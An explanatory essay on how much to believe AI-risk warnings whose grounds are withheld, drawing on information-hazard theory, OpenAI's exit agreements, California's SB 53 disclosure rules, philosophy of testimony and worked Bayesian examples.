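# Trusting warnings about AI risk when the reasons are withheld

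## What does it mean to warn about AI and withhold the reasons?

People who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes say how dangerous a system is without sharing their evidence. An employee may have signed a confidentiality agreement, or a scientist may fear that the evidence would help someone do harm. Companies also withhold evidence when the news is good, as when a developer announces that its new model passed its safety tests but does not publish the tests. Outsiders then have to decide how much to believe on the speaker's word.

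### The parts of the situation

Suppose a researcher at an AI company tells a government official: "I have an argument that systems of this kind are dangerous, but I cannot tell you what it is." The researcher is the asserter, the person or organisation that states a conclusion about AI risk. Her grounds are the evidence and arguments for that conclusion. The official is the hearer, who must decide how far to believe her. If he believes her, his belief depends on reasons that she has and he lacks, which philosophers call epistemic dependence.

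If the official repeats the warning to a minister, he becomes a relayer, someone who passes on the conclusion without having seen the grounds. If the researcher shows her argument to an outside scientist, who then tells the official whether it supports the conclusion, that scientist is an inspector. If the scientist tells the official that he can trust the argument or the researcher, the scientist is vouching.

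In one sentence, the researcher claims that the systems are dangerous, that she has an argument for this, and that she cannot share it. Some of these claims may be true while others are false. She may well have an argument, but it may be a bad one. The systems may be dangerous for reasons unrelated to her argument. She may also be right about the danger but wrong about the need for secrecy, so an official who thinks she is too secretive has not yet found a fault in the warning itself.

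A person who warns about AI withholds their reasons when they could tell the listener what those reasons are but choose not to, or have a duty not to. This differs from giving reasons the listener can't follow. If a researcher gives an official eighty pages of mathematics, the official may learn nothing from them, but other mathematicians can read the pages and find any mistakes. When the reasons are withheld, only people the researcher chooses to share them with can check them.

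A warning may instead rest on a hunch. An engineer with long experience may feel that something is off in a model's behaviour but be unable to put it into words. An inspector would have nothing to read, and releasing the engineer from every contract would not help. The official could only ask how often the engineer's hunches have come true. He cannot always tell which case he is facing, because "I cannot tell you" can mean "I am not allowed to" or "I don't know how to". The researcher herself may not be sure until she tries to write the argument down.

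### Why people withhold their grounds

One reason to withhold the grounds for a warning is that sharing them may be dangerous. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk of harm from spreading true information, or from the prospect of its spreading. Among its forms is the data hazard, which lies in specifics such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, even without details. For example, the idea of using fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a capable developer needs. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a dangerous possibility that is already public, which saves an adversary from having to search for it.

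How much the researcher can safely say depends on whether the danger lies in the data or in the idea itself. She can outline her argument and leave out dangerous data, but an outline would reveal a dangerous idea. Even a warning without reasons can do some harm because, as Bostrom pointed out, an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable.

Calling something an information hazard does not show that it should be kept secret. Bostrom catalogued the possible harms of information but left open how common or serious they are, and how they compare with its benefits. His definition also covers only true information. Someone who withholds her reasons as an information hazard is therefore claiming that at least some of them are true, without giving the hearer what he would need to check.

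Corey Wood compiled informal notes on other people's writing about information hazards for Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future. The notes suggest asking how large an effect the information could have, and how many people already know it or soon will. If several laboratories are about to find the same result, withholding it achieves little. The notes also give two reasons for suspicion. People who work on biological risks are tempted to point to particular dangers to justify their own existence, and Wood thought the same might be true in AI safety. Ideas that outsiders cannot criticise also tend to be worse. Both points are relevant to organisations that have kept research private as a matter of policy, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI.

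A contract may also stop the person making a claim from speaking. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and that even admitting the agreement existed breached it (quoted in Willison, 2024). Those who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity (the stake they had already earned), which she thought was likely worth millions of dollars. According to Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never enforced the provision and that he had not known of it. On 23 May the company told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released most of them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's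 *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo was one of those who had refused to sign, and he put nearly $2 million of equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). On 4 June 2024, he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories wrote that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how large the various risks are. The companies had only weak duties to share some of this with governments, and none to share it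 with civil society. Ordinary whistleblower law was of little use because it protects people who report illegal acts, and no law yet covered many of the risks that worried the signatories.

In their letter, Hilton and colleagues asked for less than full disclosure. They called on companies to drop agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to allow open criticism so long as trade secrets stay protected. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who go public with confidential information after other routes have failed. They accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous channel where one exists. The letter did not describe any of the non-public information, so its readers were in much the same position as the official in the example.

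An employee bound by a non-disclosure clause can still say "I think this is dangerous" while withholding the details, but a non-disparagement clause forbids even that. Silence from inside a company is therefore poor evidence that its staff are content. In autumn 2026, some British staff of Google DeepMind protested against a lifetime ban on criticism in their contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Google said it had removed the post-employment part of the ban for new hires, and an executive told staff that the company would not enforce it against leavers, but existing contracts did not change. British law already voids such a term where it would block a protected disclosure, but one employee thought the clause could still frighten people. In the United States, a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers was still pending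 on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

Companies have commercial reasons for secrecy even when there is no risk of catastrophe. Bostrom called the risk that a rival obtains a firm's know-how an intellectual property hazard, and listed ways firms guard against it, from patents and non-disclosure agreements to pay schemes that discourage staff from leaving. A developer's safety case may well describe how it trained a model, which its competitors would like to know. The company therefore has a motive to withhold the safety case whether it is strong or weak, which makes it hard for a hearer to tell from the secrecy which it is.

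Security researchers withhold information for a shorter time. Their norm, which Nonlinear recorded in its notes, is not to publicise a vulnerability until a fix exists. Someone who finds a way around a model's safeguards might tell the developer, wait for the repair, and then publish. Hearers can accept this kind of withholding most easily, because they will eventually see the reasons and can remember who turned out to be right. An information hazard may never become safe to publish. Nonlinear's notes also support caution in doubtful cases, because it is much easier to release a secret later than to take back something already public.

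### How much the asserter can still show

Withholding comes in degrees. The researcher in the example gave only her conclusion. She could also have described the type of evidence, for example that it was an experiment on a model already in public use and that two colleagues had repeated it. The official would then know whom to ask and what sort of mistake to suspect. Nonlinear's notes similarly recommend stating a danger a few levels more abstractly, since the argument often still works at that level.

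She could go further and hand over a redacted report, one whose public version marks where passages have been removed. The official can read the reasoning around the gaps and judge how much of the conclusion depends on what is missing. Or she could disclose everything to a few chosen people, who inspect it on everyone else's behalf. An asserter can combine the two, as developers did when METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed their redacted risk reports.

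California requires some AI developers to disclose information about catastrophic risk under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law on 29 September 2025. The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

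A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. It must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version and keep the unredacted text for five years. Such a description might read "two paragraphs on how testers got past the safeguards, removed for public safety". But the description is required only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so the most sensitive cuts may come with the least explanation. The redaction rule also does not require any official to approve a cut beforehand or to read the unredacted text.

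Other parts of the Act cover disclosure to specific recipients. Large developers must give the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are exempt from public records requests. A developer may not use a contract to stop employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents from reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. This protection does not cover reports to newspapers. Large developers also face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless they made it reasonably and in good faith.

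In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that the law trusts companies to disclose their evidence and empowers public bodies to verify it, but that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. The law may also change. As of 29 November 2026, no federal statute had overridden state AI laws, but a bill that would limit state rules on risk transparency was before Congress (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

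### Credence, odds and Bayes' rule

Numbers help in asking how much a warning should change a hearer's belief. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, so someone with a credence of 0.2 in rain thinks rain is 20 per cent likely. Odds express the same information as the ratio of the chance that a claim is true to the chance that it is false. A credence of *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so 0.2 becomes 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. Converting back, the credence is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

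The likelihood ratio says how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule then gives the effect of the evidence:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose Tom thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of rain this afternoon. His sister, who has seen the forecast, texts him to take an umbrella but gives no reason. He knows from experience that she sends such a text on 80 per cent of the days when it later rains and on 10 per cent of the days that stay dry. The likelihood ratio is 80/10, or 8. Multiplying his original odds of 1 to 4 by 8 gives 2 to 1, so his estimate of the chance of rain rises to about 67 per cent. Counting days gives the same answer. Out of 100 days like this one, 20 are wet and she texts on 16 of them, while 80 are dry and she texts on 8, so it rains on 16 of the 24 days she texts.

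If the sister were more anxious and also texted on 60 per cent of dry days, the likelihood ratio would fall to 80/60, or about 1.3, and Tom's credence would rise only from 20 to 25 per cent. She would still text on just as many wet days, but he would learn little from a text because she would probably have sent it even if the day were dry.

Tom never sees the forecast, so he applies the rule to the fact that his sister sent the message. The official can treat the researcher's warning the same way. He has to ask how much more likely she would be to say this if the systems are dangerous than if they are not. Unlike Tom, he doesn't have years of texts from the researcher to help him work out the percentages.

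## Can someone be justified in believing a claim without seeing the reasons?

Tom took his umbrella because his sister told him to, although he had not seen the forecast. Most people, and nearly all philosophers, would call that reasonable. Someone can be justified in a belief, meaning he has good enough reason to hold it, even when only another person has the evidence. Philosophers disagree about where that justification comes from. Their answers matter more when the speaker refuses to explain her reasons, because hearers often decide whom to believe by asking questions.

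### Hardwig's case for relying on other people's reasons

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) began with the many things he believed without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He used "evidence" to mean anything that helps establish that a claim is true, including facts and sound arguments.

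Hardwig argued that a person who has no evidence for a claim can be justified in believing it if they have good reasons to believe that someone else has good evidence for it. For example, a driver can believe a garage attendant who says the oil is fine, without checking it himself, because he has reason to think that the attendant checked it. To rely on an expert, someone needs reason to think that the expert has studied the question systematically and at length.

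Hardwig thought this was an odd kind of reason, because it adds nothing to the case for the claim. If a doctor knows of ten studies showing that a drug works, and her patient learns that she knows of them, there are still only ten studies. Hardwig therefore declined to call the patient's reason "evidence" that the drug works. In the rain example, the sister's text did count as evidence, because it raised Tom's estimate of the chance of rain, but the forecaster would have learned nothing new from it. Hardwig accepted that people might argue over the word "evidence", but his main point was that B's reasons depend on A's.

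So a chain of people who rely on one another must end with someone who has the evidence. If everyone at a company believes that a model is safe only because their colleagues believe it, none of them has a good reason to believe it. In the earlier example, the researcher who warns the official may only be repeating what a colleague told her. The official cannot see her grounds, so he needs some reason to think that she, or someone she relies on, ran the tests or worked through the argument.

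Hardwig pointed out that a layman may not have studied a question, may be unable to study it, and may not understand the evidence even when shown it. He suspected that he himself could never follow the mathematics behind relativity. He argued that if people in this position could not be justified in believing a claim, most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational. As a culture's knowledge grew, its members would become less rational, because each would have seen a smaller share of the evidence. Hardwig found this absurd. He also thought that someone who insisted on working everything out for himself would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

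Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig described a physics paper on short-lived "charmed" particles that had 99 authors. About 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors did not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence, or the group knows it and no single member does.

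Hardwig concluded that a layman may raise an objection but should let the experts decide whether it is a good one. In his view, a patient should not diagnose himself, even after reading up on his illness. The main exception is a layman who has reason to think that the expert is lying, biased or protecting colleagues. Hardwig also granted that a layman can have good reasons to trust an expert who turns out to be wrong, or who never had good reasons for the claim.

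In a 1991 paper, Hardwig turned to the expert's character. *Believing on Trust* (Kappel, 2014) sets out, step by step, Hardwig's account of how a hearer comes to rely on a speaker. The hearer knows what the speaker said and believes that she meant it. He also believes that she knows what would count as a good reason, has one, and does not mistake bad reasons for good ones. An honest researcher can fail on the last point if she is too fond of her own argument. A trustworthy speaker therefore has to be truthful, competent and conscientious.

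Hardwig doubted that self-interest or supervision could keep scientists honest. He thought cheats escaped detection too often, and that researchers dealt with one another too few times for the threat of lost cooperation to deter cheating. He concluded that scientists have "no alternative to trust", and must trust one another's character as well as skill. Other philosophers, including Jonathan Adler and Alvin Goldman, thought he underestimated how much evidence scientists have about one another's reliability.

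Kappel added that trust can give someone knowledge only if it tends to pick out trustworthy sources and the hearer would withdraw it on seeing strong signs that a source was unreliable. A person who would have believed anybody does not gain knowledge by happening to believe an honest expert. But the hearer need not do all the sorting himself, because his society may do much of it for him. For example, a patient can trust a hospital doctor partly because medical schools and licensing boards have already turned away many incompetent people.

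### What changes when the speaker refuses to show her evidence

Hardwig's 1985 paper is about people who lack the time, training or ability to examine the evidence. It does not discuss experts who keep their evidence from people who could examine it, so applying his argument to the researcher's warning goes beyond what he wrote. Suppose the official has an adviser who has tested AI models for ten years. The adviser could read the researcher's argument in an afternoon and judge whether it works, but the researcher will not share it.

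Hardwig's main principle still holds whether the adviser lacks the researcher's evidence because he couldn't understand it or because she won't share it. He may know that she worked on the system for two years, has admitted mistakes in the past, and gave up a well-paid job to speak. These facts can give him good reasons to believe that she has good reasons.

Hardwig's argument about complex cultures supports her less. Someone could refuse to believe any claim whose author deliberately hides the reasons for it, and still believe his doctor, his encyclopaedia and the physicists. He would lose few of his beliefs, because most of what people learn from others does not rest on secrets. The argument therefore works against someone who says it is never reasonable to believe without evidence, but not against someone who only distrusts secrecy.

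The adviser also has less reason to defer than Hardwig's layman. The layman defers because he would judge the evidence poorly, whereas the adviser can judge it well but hasn't seen all of it. If he notices a gap in the researcher's outline, it may well be real, though she may have filled it in the part she is withholding. He can reasonably keep his objection while allowing that she may have an answer.

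The biggest loss is that experts can no longer check each other's arguments. Hardwig said that bias matters less among peers because "they will be found out." Colleagues can test an argument whatever its author's motives. If the researcher shows her argument to nobody, rival experts are in the same position as laymen, and everyone can reasonably question her motives. The adviser may want to know who pays her and what she stands to gain, which he could ignore if he could see the argument.

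A defender of the researcher could reply that experts check each other less than outsiders imagine. Hardwig wrote that scientists do not repeat an experiment unless it is important and something about it seems suspicious, so secrecy about routine results may remove a check that nobody would have made. But a claim that an AI system could cause a catastrophe is important, and many people would want to test it. Even one doubtful reader could start looking for a mistake if the argument were public, but cannot while the reasons are withheld. The researcher also knows that no critic will go through her work, which may make her less careful even if she is entirely honest.

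Secrecy also makes disagreements between experts harder to judge. Hardwig thought that a layman who cannot tell which experts are better should suspend judgement when they disagree. Suppose five experts who have read only the public evidence think a model is safe, while the researcher thinks it is dangerous. The official should not count this as five votes against one, because she may know something that would change their minds, though they might also quickly find an error in her argument. The official should first ask whether the five have seen what she has seen.

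### What theories of testimony imply about a refusal

Philosophers use "testimony" for anything one person tells another, in or out of court. Their theories mostly deal with everyday cases, such as asking a stranger for directions, so we largely have to infer what they imply about the researcher who answers "how do you know?" with "I can't say".

Reductionists think a hearer is justified in believing a speaker's claim only if the hearer has positive reasons to think the speaker is reliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, these reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony, and the hearer must have no outstanding reason to think the claim is false. The view goes back to David Hume, who wrote in the eighteenth century that people trust witnesses only because they have observed that reports usually match the facts, as the Internet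 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* explains.

C. A. J. Coady objected that nobody has personally checked enough reports, and that Hume relied on other people's observations when he described his evidence. James Van Cleve replied that he had confirmed thousands of reports over his life, including that the Grand Canyon exists and that there was beer in the fridge. In his view, trust depends on how many of the checks came out right, rather than on what share of all reports he has checked. But people are reliable on some subjects and unreliable on others, so a good record on everyday matters gives a hearer little reason to trust claims about AI risk.

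For this reason, some reductionists ask for evidence about the particular speaker, subject and occasion. Elizabeth Fricker, who holds a view of this kind, also thinks that hearers have a duty to watch speakers for signs of untrustworthiness. On this view, the official could still believe the researcher, since he can learn that she is reliable without seeing her evidence. But he would lose one of the best ways of watching her, which is to ask how she knows. A confused speaker may contradict herself when asked this, and a dishonest one may become vague. Because the researcher declines to answer, the official has to look elsewhere for reasons to trust her, for example in her past predictions.

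Critics object that Fricker's standard is too strict, because travellers reasonably believe strangers who tell them that the hotel is three blocks away. One reply is that the situation gives the traveller reasons to believe the answer. Strangers seldom gain anything by lying about hotels, and the traveller will soon find out whether the answer was right. The official lacks these reasons, because the researcher may have something to gain or lose and years may pass before anyone knows whether she was right.

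Anti-reductionists think that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason not to. Thomas Reid pointed out that if trust came from experience, it would grow as people got older, but it is strongest in young children. Coady argued that we could not work out what other people's words mean without assuming they mostly speak the truth. Tyler Burge distinguished an entitlement to believe, which a hearer can have without being aware of it, from a justification, which the hearer is aware of. Opponents answer that this rule would let people believe an anonymous blogger just because they knew nothing against him.

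Philosophers call a reason to doubt a claim or its source a defeater. For an anti-reductionist, the answer depends on whether the researcher's refusal is a defeater, which it need not be. If the official knows she signed a confidentiality agreement, he would expect an honest person in her position to refuse too. He has more cause for doubt if she will not say what prevents her from answering, or if she freely discusses the points in her favour and cites secrecy only for the awkward ones.

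Even if the refusal is not a defeater, the official may be falsely reassured by having none. Leefmann and Lesle argue in *Knowledge from Scientific Expert Testimony without Epistemic Trust* that the rule "believe unless you have a defeater" fails for non-experts because they would not recognise a defeater. The official's adviser would recognise a flaw in the researcher's argument, but he hasn't read it, so the official would probably have no defeater even if the argument were bad. Some anti-reductionists also require hearers to stay alert for defeaters, but this helps only when hearers have something to examine.

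A third group of philosophers defends the assurance view, on which speakers give people a reason to believe by taking responsibility for what they tell them. In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Moran (2005) argued that this reason differs in kind from ordinary evidence. A fingerprint in a shop is evidence that someone was there whether or not he meant to leave it, but an assurance counts as a reason only because the speaker intends to give it. *Understanding that We’re Getting Told*, a response to Moran, quotes his description of the speaker as "presenting himself as accountable for the truth of P", where P is the claim he makes.

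In *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, Hinchman (2005) compared telling someone something to inviting them to trust you. If a woman tells a man that it is noon and he sees no reason to believe her, he slights her by refusing her invitation. He does not slight her if he only doubts her watch, perhaps because he saw her knock it against a lamp-post. When the reasons for a warning are withheld, it is harder to separate doubt about the speaker from doubt about her evidence. The official might trust the researcher completely and still suspect that her experiment was faulty. But she has not told him which experiment it was, so he can only decide how far to trust her to have checked it.

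The invitation also places a duty on the speaker. If someone later challenges the man about the time, he may ask the woman for her reason. Hinchman wrote that if she could not or would not give one, it would be "an abuse of your status as teller". He compared this with the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that people who assert something commit themselves to being able to show they were entitled to say it. Hinchman thought a speaker owes this to the person she told.

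Taken literally, this counts against the researcher, who tells the official that the systems are dangerous but refuses to say why. However, she announced the refusal when she gave the warning, so she can reasonably be read as vouching for the claim without offering to defend it to him, as a speaker normally would. He can accept this and still have some reason to believe her, though a weaker one than if she had agreed to answer questions. A speaker treats her hearer worse if she first invites his trust and claims a need for secrecy only when challenged.

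She might also meet part of the duty. Hinchman noted that the standard for a satisfactory answer is not very high in everyday conversation. "I looked at my watch" is normally enough to explain how someone knows the time. The researcher could similarly say that she ran an experiment and that two colleagues repeated it. But the official can reasonably expect more support for a claim about a catastrophe than for a claim about the time.

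People can also hold a speaker to account without hearing her reasons. California penalizes large developers for false statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that redacts its evidence still risks a penalty if it lies. The law has a good-faith exception, so the penalty protects more against dishonesty than against honest mistakes.

Sanford Goldberg and Benjamin McMyler have pointed out that hearers can also pass challenges back to the speaker. If the minister asks the official how he knows that the systems are dangerous, the official can say that the researcher told him and refer the minister to her. This is normally a proper answer, because she has taken responsibility for defending the claim. If she won't answer either, the minister knows whom to blame if the warning proves false, but is no closer to knowing whether it is true. This would change if the researcher agreed to defend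 the claim to someone else, such as a scientist with security clearance.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem that Jennifer Lackey raised for the assurance view. A friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and a stranger overhears. The friend gave the assurance only to you. Yet if you and the stranger know the same things about him and are equally good at judging what people say, it is hard to see why your belief should be better justified than the stranger's. A journalist who overheard the researcher's warning would likewise have as much reason to believe it as the official. If so, the researcher's promise to stand behind the claim matters mainly because people tend to be more careful when they expect others to hold them responsible. A reductionist can accept that too, by treating the promise as further evidence about the speaker.

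Other philosophers think that whether a hearer is justified depends on facts he may be unable to see. On the inheritance view, the speaker's own evidence justifies the hearer's belief, even if she never describes it. The researcher's argument would then support the official's belief as well as it supports her own, but this wouldn't help him find out how good the argument is.

A well-known objection to the inheritance view involves withheld evidence. Two detectives each tell you that exactly one person robbed a restaurant, but neither shares their evidence. One has evidence that only Steph did it, and the other has evidence that only Seth did. It seems reasonable for you to believe that there was exactly one thief. But if you had inherited both detectives' evidence, it would conflict and would not support that conclusion.

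The example supports the idea that people can reasonably believe a claim without seeing the reasons for it. It also suggests that it is risky to treat several warnings as agreement when the reasons are withheld. Suppose one researcher thinks a model is dangerous because it obeys every instruction, however harmful, and another thinks it is dangerous because it ignores instructions. If the official hears only their conclusions, he will think the two experts agree and won't see that at least one of them is badly wrong about the model.

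Reliabilists say that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it. Kappel used this idea to defend some cases in which a person believes a friend more firmly than the person's evidence about the friend warrants. The belief can still be justified if the friend is trustworthy and the person's trust meets Kappel's two conditions. Kappel did not defend reliabilism itself, which remains controversial.

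One objection to reliabilism is especially awkward for the official. Suppose Rebecca, who is reliable, tells you that traffic is bad on one road, and Umar, who is not, tells you that another road is clear. Some reliabilists would have to say that you are justified in believing Rebecca but not Umar, even though you have no way to tell which of them is reliable. The official is in a similar position if a researcher privately warns him about a model and its developer privately assures him that it is safe. Learning that he is justified in believing whichever of them is reliable would not help him, because he is trying to find out which one that is.

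The most useful question for someone who has to decide is therefore the reductionists' question of what reasons he has to think that this speaker is reliable about this subject. Even a hearer who trusts people by default has to ask it when a great deal depends on the answer and he cannot examine the argument.

### Does an expert's word replace the hearer's own reasons?

Suppose the official has already read the published safety tests and the main public arguments about the model, and thinks it is probably safe. Then the researcher warns him that it is not. He has to decide how much, if at all, he should still rely on what he has read.

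Linda Zagzebski argued that an authority's word that p is true "replaces my other reasons relevant to p and is not simply added to them". An authority here means an expert who is better placed than the hearer to judge the question. On this view, if a botanist says that a plant is poison oak, a walker who thought it was harmless because of the shape of its leaves should stop counting the leaves as a reason. Arnon Keren has defended a version of the same view. Lackey disagrees, and thinks that an expert's word is a very strong reason that the hearer should weigh together with the reasons he already has.

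Lackey objects to replacement with the example of an otherwise reliable pastor who tells a member of his church that women are inherently inferior to men. If the pastor's word replaced all the listener's other reasons, the listener could be justified in believing him, however much the listener knew to the contrary. On Lackey's view, the listener keeps those other reasons and can conclude that the pastor is wrong.

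None of this was written about secret evidence on AI, but the official can apply both views. If he treats the researcher as an authority and follows Zagzebski, he sets aside the published tests and believes the model is dangerous. If he follows Lackey, he becomes more worried, but how much more depends on how strong the published tests were.

Letting an expert's judgment replace the hearer's own reasons makes most sense when the expert has already taken those reasons into account. The botanist has seen leaves of that shape before and knows that they can mislead. If the official weighed the leaves again after hearing from her, he would be giving weight to something she had already considered and dismissed. A reader of a published argument can check whether the expert has dealt with the opposing evidence, but the researcher's argument is withheld, so the official cannot check whether she knows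 about the published tests or has an answer to them. He could at least ask her whether she has read them, which she can probably answer without revealing her argument.

It is also less clear that the researcher is an authority for every hearer. The minister knows nothing about AI, so, like Hardwig's patient, he would probably do badly if he weighed the technical arguments himself. The official's adviser is already an expert. The researcher may have seen something he hasn't, but that doesn't make her a better judge of the evidence they have both read, so he has good reason to keep relying on his own judgement of the published tests.

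When people cannot inspect a researcher's argument, they have another reason to weigh the public evidence alongside her conclusion, because it is one of the few things they can check her conclusion against. An official who discarded that evidence as soon as she spoke would find it harder to notice if she were wrong. The same applies to reassuring claims. If a developer says that secret tests show a model to be safe, people should still consider the public reports of the model behaving dangerously.

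But when the official weighs the researcher's warning alongside his other reasons, he risks counting the same reason twice. Her secret argument may be largely one he has already read in public, perhaps with a few confidential details added. If he then treats her warning as entirely new evidence, he will become too confident that the model is dangerous. If her argument rests on an experiment that nobody outside the company knows about, her warning should move him much more. He can't tell from her conclusion alone which is the case. She can often tell him which public arguments she relies on and whether she also has new evidence, without revealing what that evidence is.

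## How far should an unexplained warning change a probability?

The official can estimate how much weight to give the researcher's warning without knowing her argument. He needs to judge how likely the danger was before she spoke, how often she gets such things right, and how readily she would warn about a safe system. Nobody has measured these rates for warnings about AI, so the figures here are assumptions. They are still useful because some of the results are hard to guess without calculating them.

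### A single warning

Suppose the official initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the systems are dangerous. There is some probability, *r*, that the researcher tracks the truth, meaning that she warns if the systems are dangerous and stays silent if they are not. Otherwise, she warns 30 per cent of the time whether or not they are dangerous.

If *r* = 0.5, she has an even chance of tracking the truth. When the systems are dangerous, she is certain to warn if she tracks the truth and has a 30 per cent chance of warning if she does not, so her overall chance of warning is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.3), or 65 per cent. When the systems are safe, she warns only if she is not tracking the truth, so the chance is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15 per cent. The likelihood ratio is 65/15, about 4.3. This raises the official's odds from 1:9 to 4.3:9, a credence of 32.5 per cent.

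Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 2,000 cases like this one, 200 involve a real danger and she warns in 130 of them. The other 1,800 are safe and she warns in 270. So 130 of her 400 warnings are true.

| Chance that she tracks the truth (*r*) | Warns if dangerous | Warns if safe | Likelihood ratio | Credence after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37% | 27% | 1.4 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 15% | 4.3 | 32.5% |
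| 0.9 | 93% | 3% | 31 | 77.5% |

Most systems in this example are safe, so there are many more chances for a false alarm than for a true one. That is why the figure in the middle row may seem too low for a researcher who is as likely as not to be a perfect guide. The warning should also change the official's opinion of her. In the 1,000 cases where she is a perfect guide she warns only 100 times, and in the other 1,000 she warns 300 times, so a warning lowers the chance that she is a perfect guide from 50 to 25 per cent. Similarly, when a friend reports seeing a celebrity in the supermarket, people think it a little more likely that the celebrity was there and a little more likely that the friend has poor eyesight.

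As with Tom's anxious sister, the rate of false alarms matters a great deal. If *r* stays at 0.5 but the researcher warns only 5 per cent of the time when she is not tracking the truth, the official's credence rises to 70 per cent. If she warns 60 per cent of the time in those cases, it rises only to 23 per cent. Her past predictions can help him estimate both this rate and *r*.

The same method works for reassurance. Suppose a developer has a 50 per cent chance of reporting accurately whether its model is safe, and otherwise says it is safe 95 per cent of the time because it wants to sell the model. It would say this about 97.5 per cent of the time if the model were safe and 47.5 per cent of the time if it were dangerous. This reassurance should lower the official's credence in the danger from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent. Most of the developer's reassurances would be true, but mainly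 because most of the models were already safe.

### When many people could have warned

These sums assume that the official chose whom to listen to before he knew what she would say. In practice, he may be hearing from her because she warned. Suppose 20 people were in a position to raise the alarm, and each had a 15 per cent chance of doing so even if the systems were safe, independently of the others. If the systems are safe, the chance that all 20 stay silent is 0.85²⁰, or about 4 per cent, so the chance that at least one of them warns is about 96 per cent.

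The official learns almost nothing about the danger from the mere fact that someone gave a warning. Even if a warning were certain when the danger was real, its probability would still be 0.96 when the danger was not. The likelihood ratio would be only 1/0.96, or about 1.04, and his credence would rise from 10 per cent to 10.4 per cent. A newspaper that looks for one worried insider at a large AI company will probably find one whether or not the danger is real.

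He would learn much more from the number who warned. If all 20 people were like the researcher with *r* = 0.5, and they formed their views separately, about 3 would warn about a safe system and about 13 about a dangerous one. A single warning would then lower his probability of danger, because 19 other well-placed people had seen no reason to warn. But he would learn little from their silence if they weren't free to speak, for example because of a non-disparagement clause.

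A related argument came up in a 2022 online discussion of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's "Death with Dignity" announcement. One participant noted that many people in AI say they have important secrets, and that many of these people have fairly impressive achievements. Hardly any of their secrets can be enough to produce artificial general intelligence, a system as capable as people across most kinds of work. Without separate evidence, outsiders should therefore put the chance that a particular researcher has such a secret at close to zero. The researcher could provide evidence without revealing the secret, for example by demonstrating what it makes possible.

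This argument applies less well to warnings. If a hundred people each claim to have the one missing piece of a machine, at least 99 of them are wrong, but a hundred people who warn that a machine is dangerous could all be right. So the number of people giving warnings is not in itself a reason to dismiss them. The argument does apply when a warning depends on a private discovery. If the researcher says that she alone has found the method that will make AI dangerous, the official should ask how many others have said the same and how often such discoveries have worked.

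### What the refusal adds

So far the official has responded only to the researcher's conclusion. The researcher's refusal to explain it is also evidence, and its effect depends on whether people withhold their reasons more often when the danger is real or when it is not.

Of the 400 warnings, 130 were true and 270 false. If people who warn withhold their reasons 50 per cent of the time when the danger is real and 80 per cent when it is not, 65 true warnings and 216 false ones come without an explanation. The official's credence then falls from 32.5 per cent to 65/281, or 23 per cent. If the percentages are reversed, 104 true warnings and 135 false ones are unexplained, and his credence rises to 43.5 per cent.

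If the percentages are equal, the refusal makes no difference. They are roughly equal when a contract covers everything the researcher learned at work, because she would have to refuse whether her evidence was good or bad. The refusal should also make no further difference if the official based his estimate of her reliability on earlier warnings that she didn't explain either, because the results of those warnings already include the effect of her secrecy.

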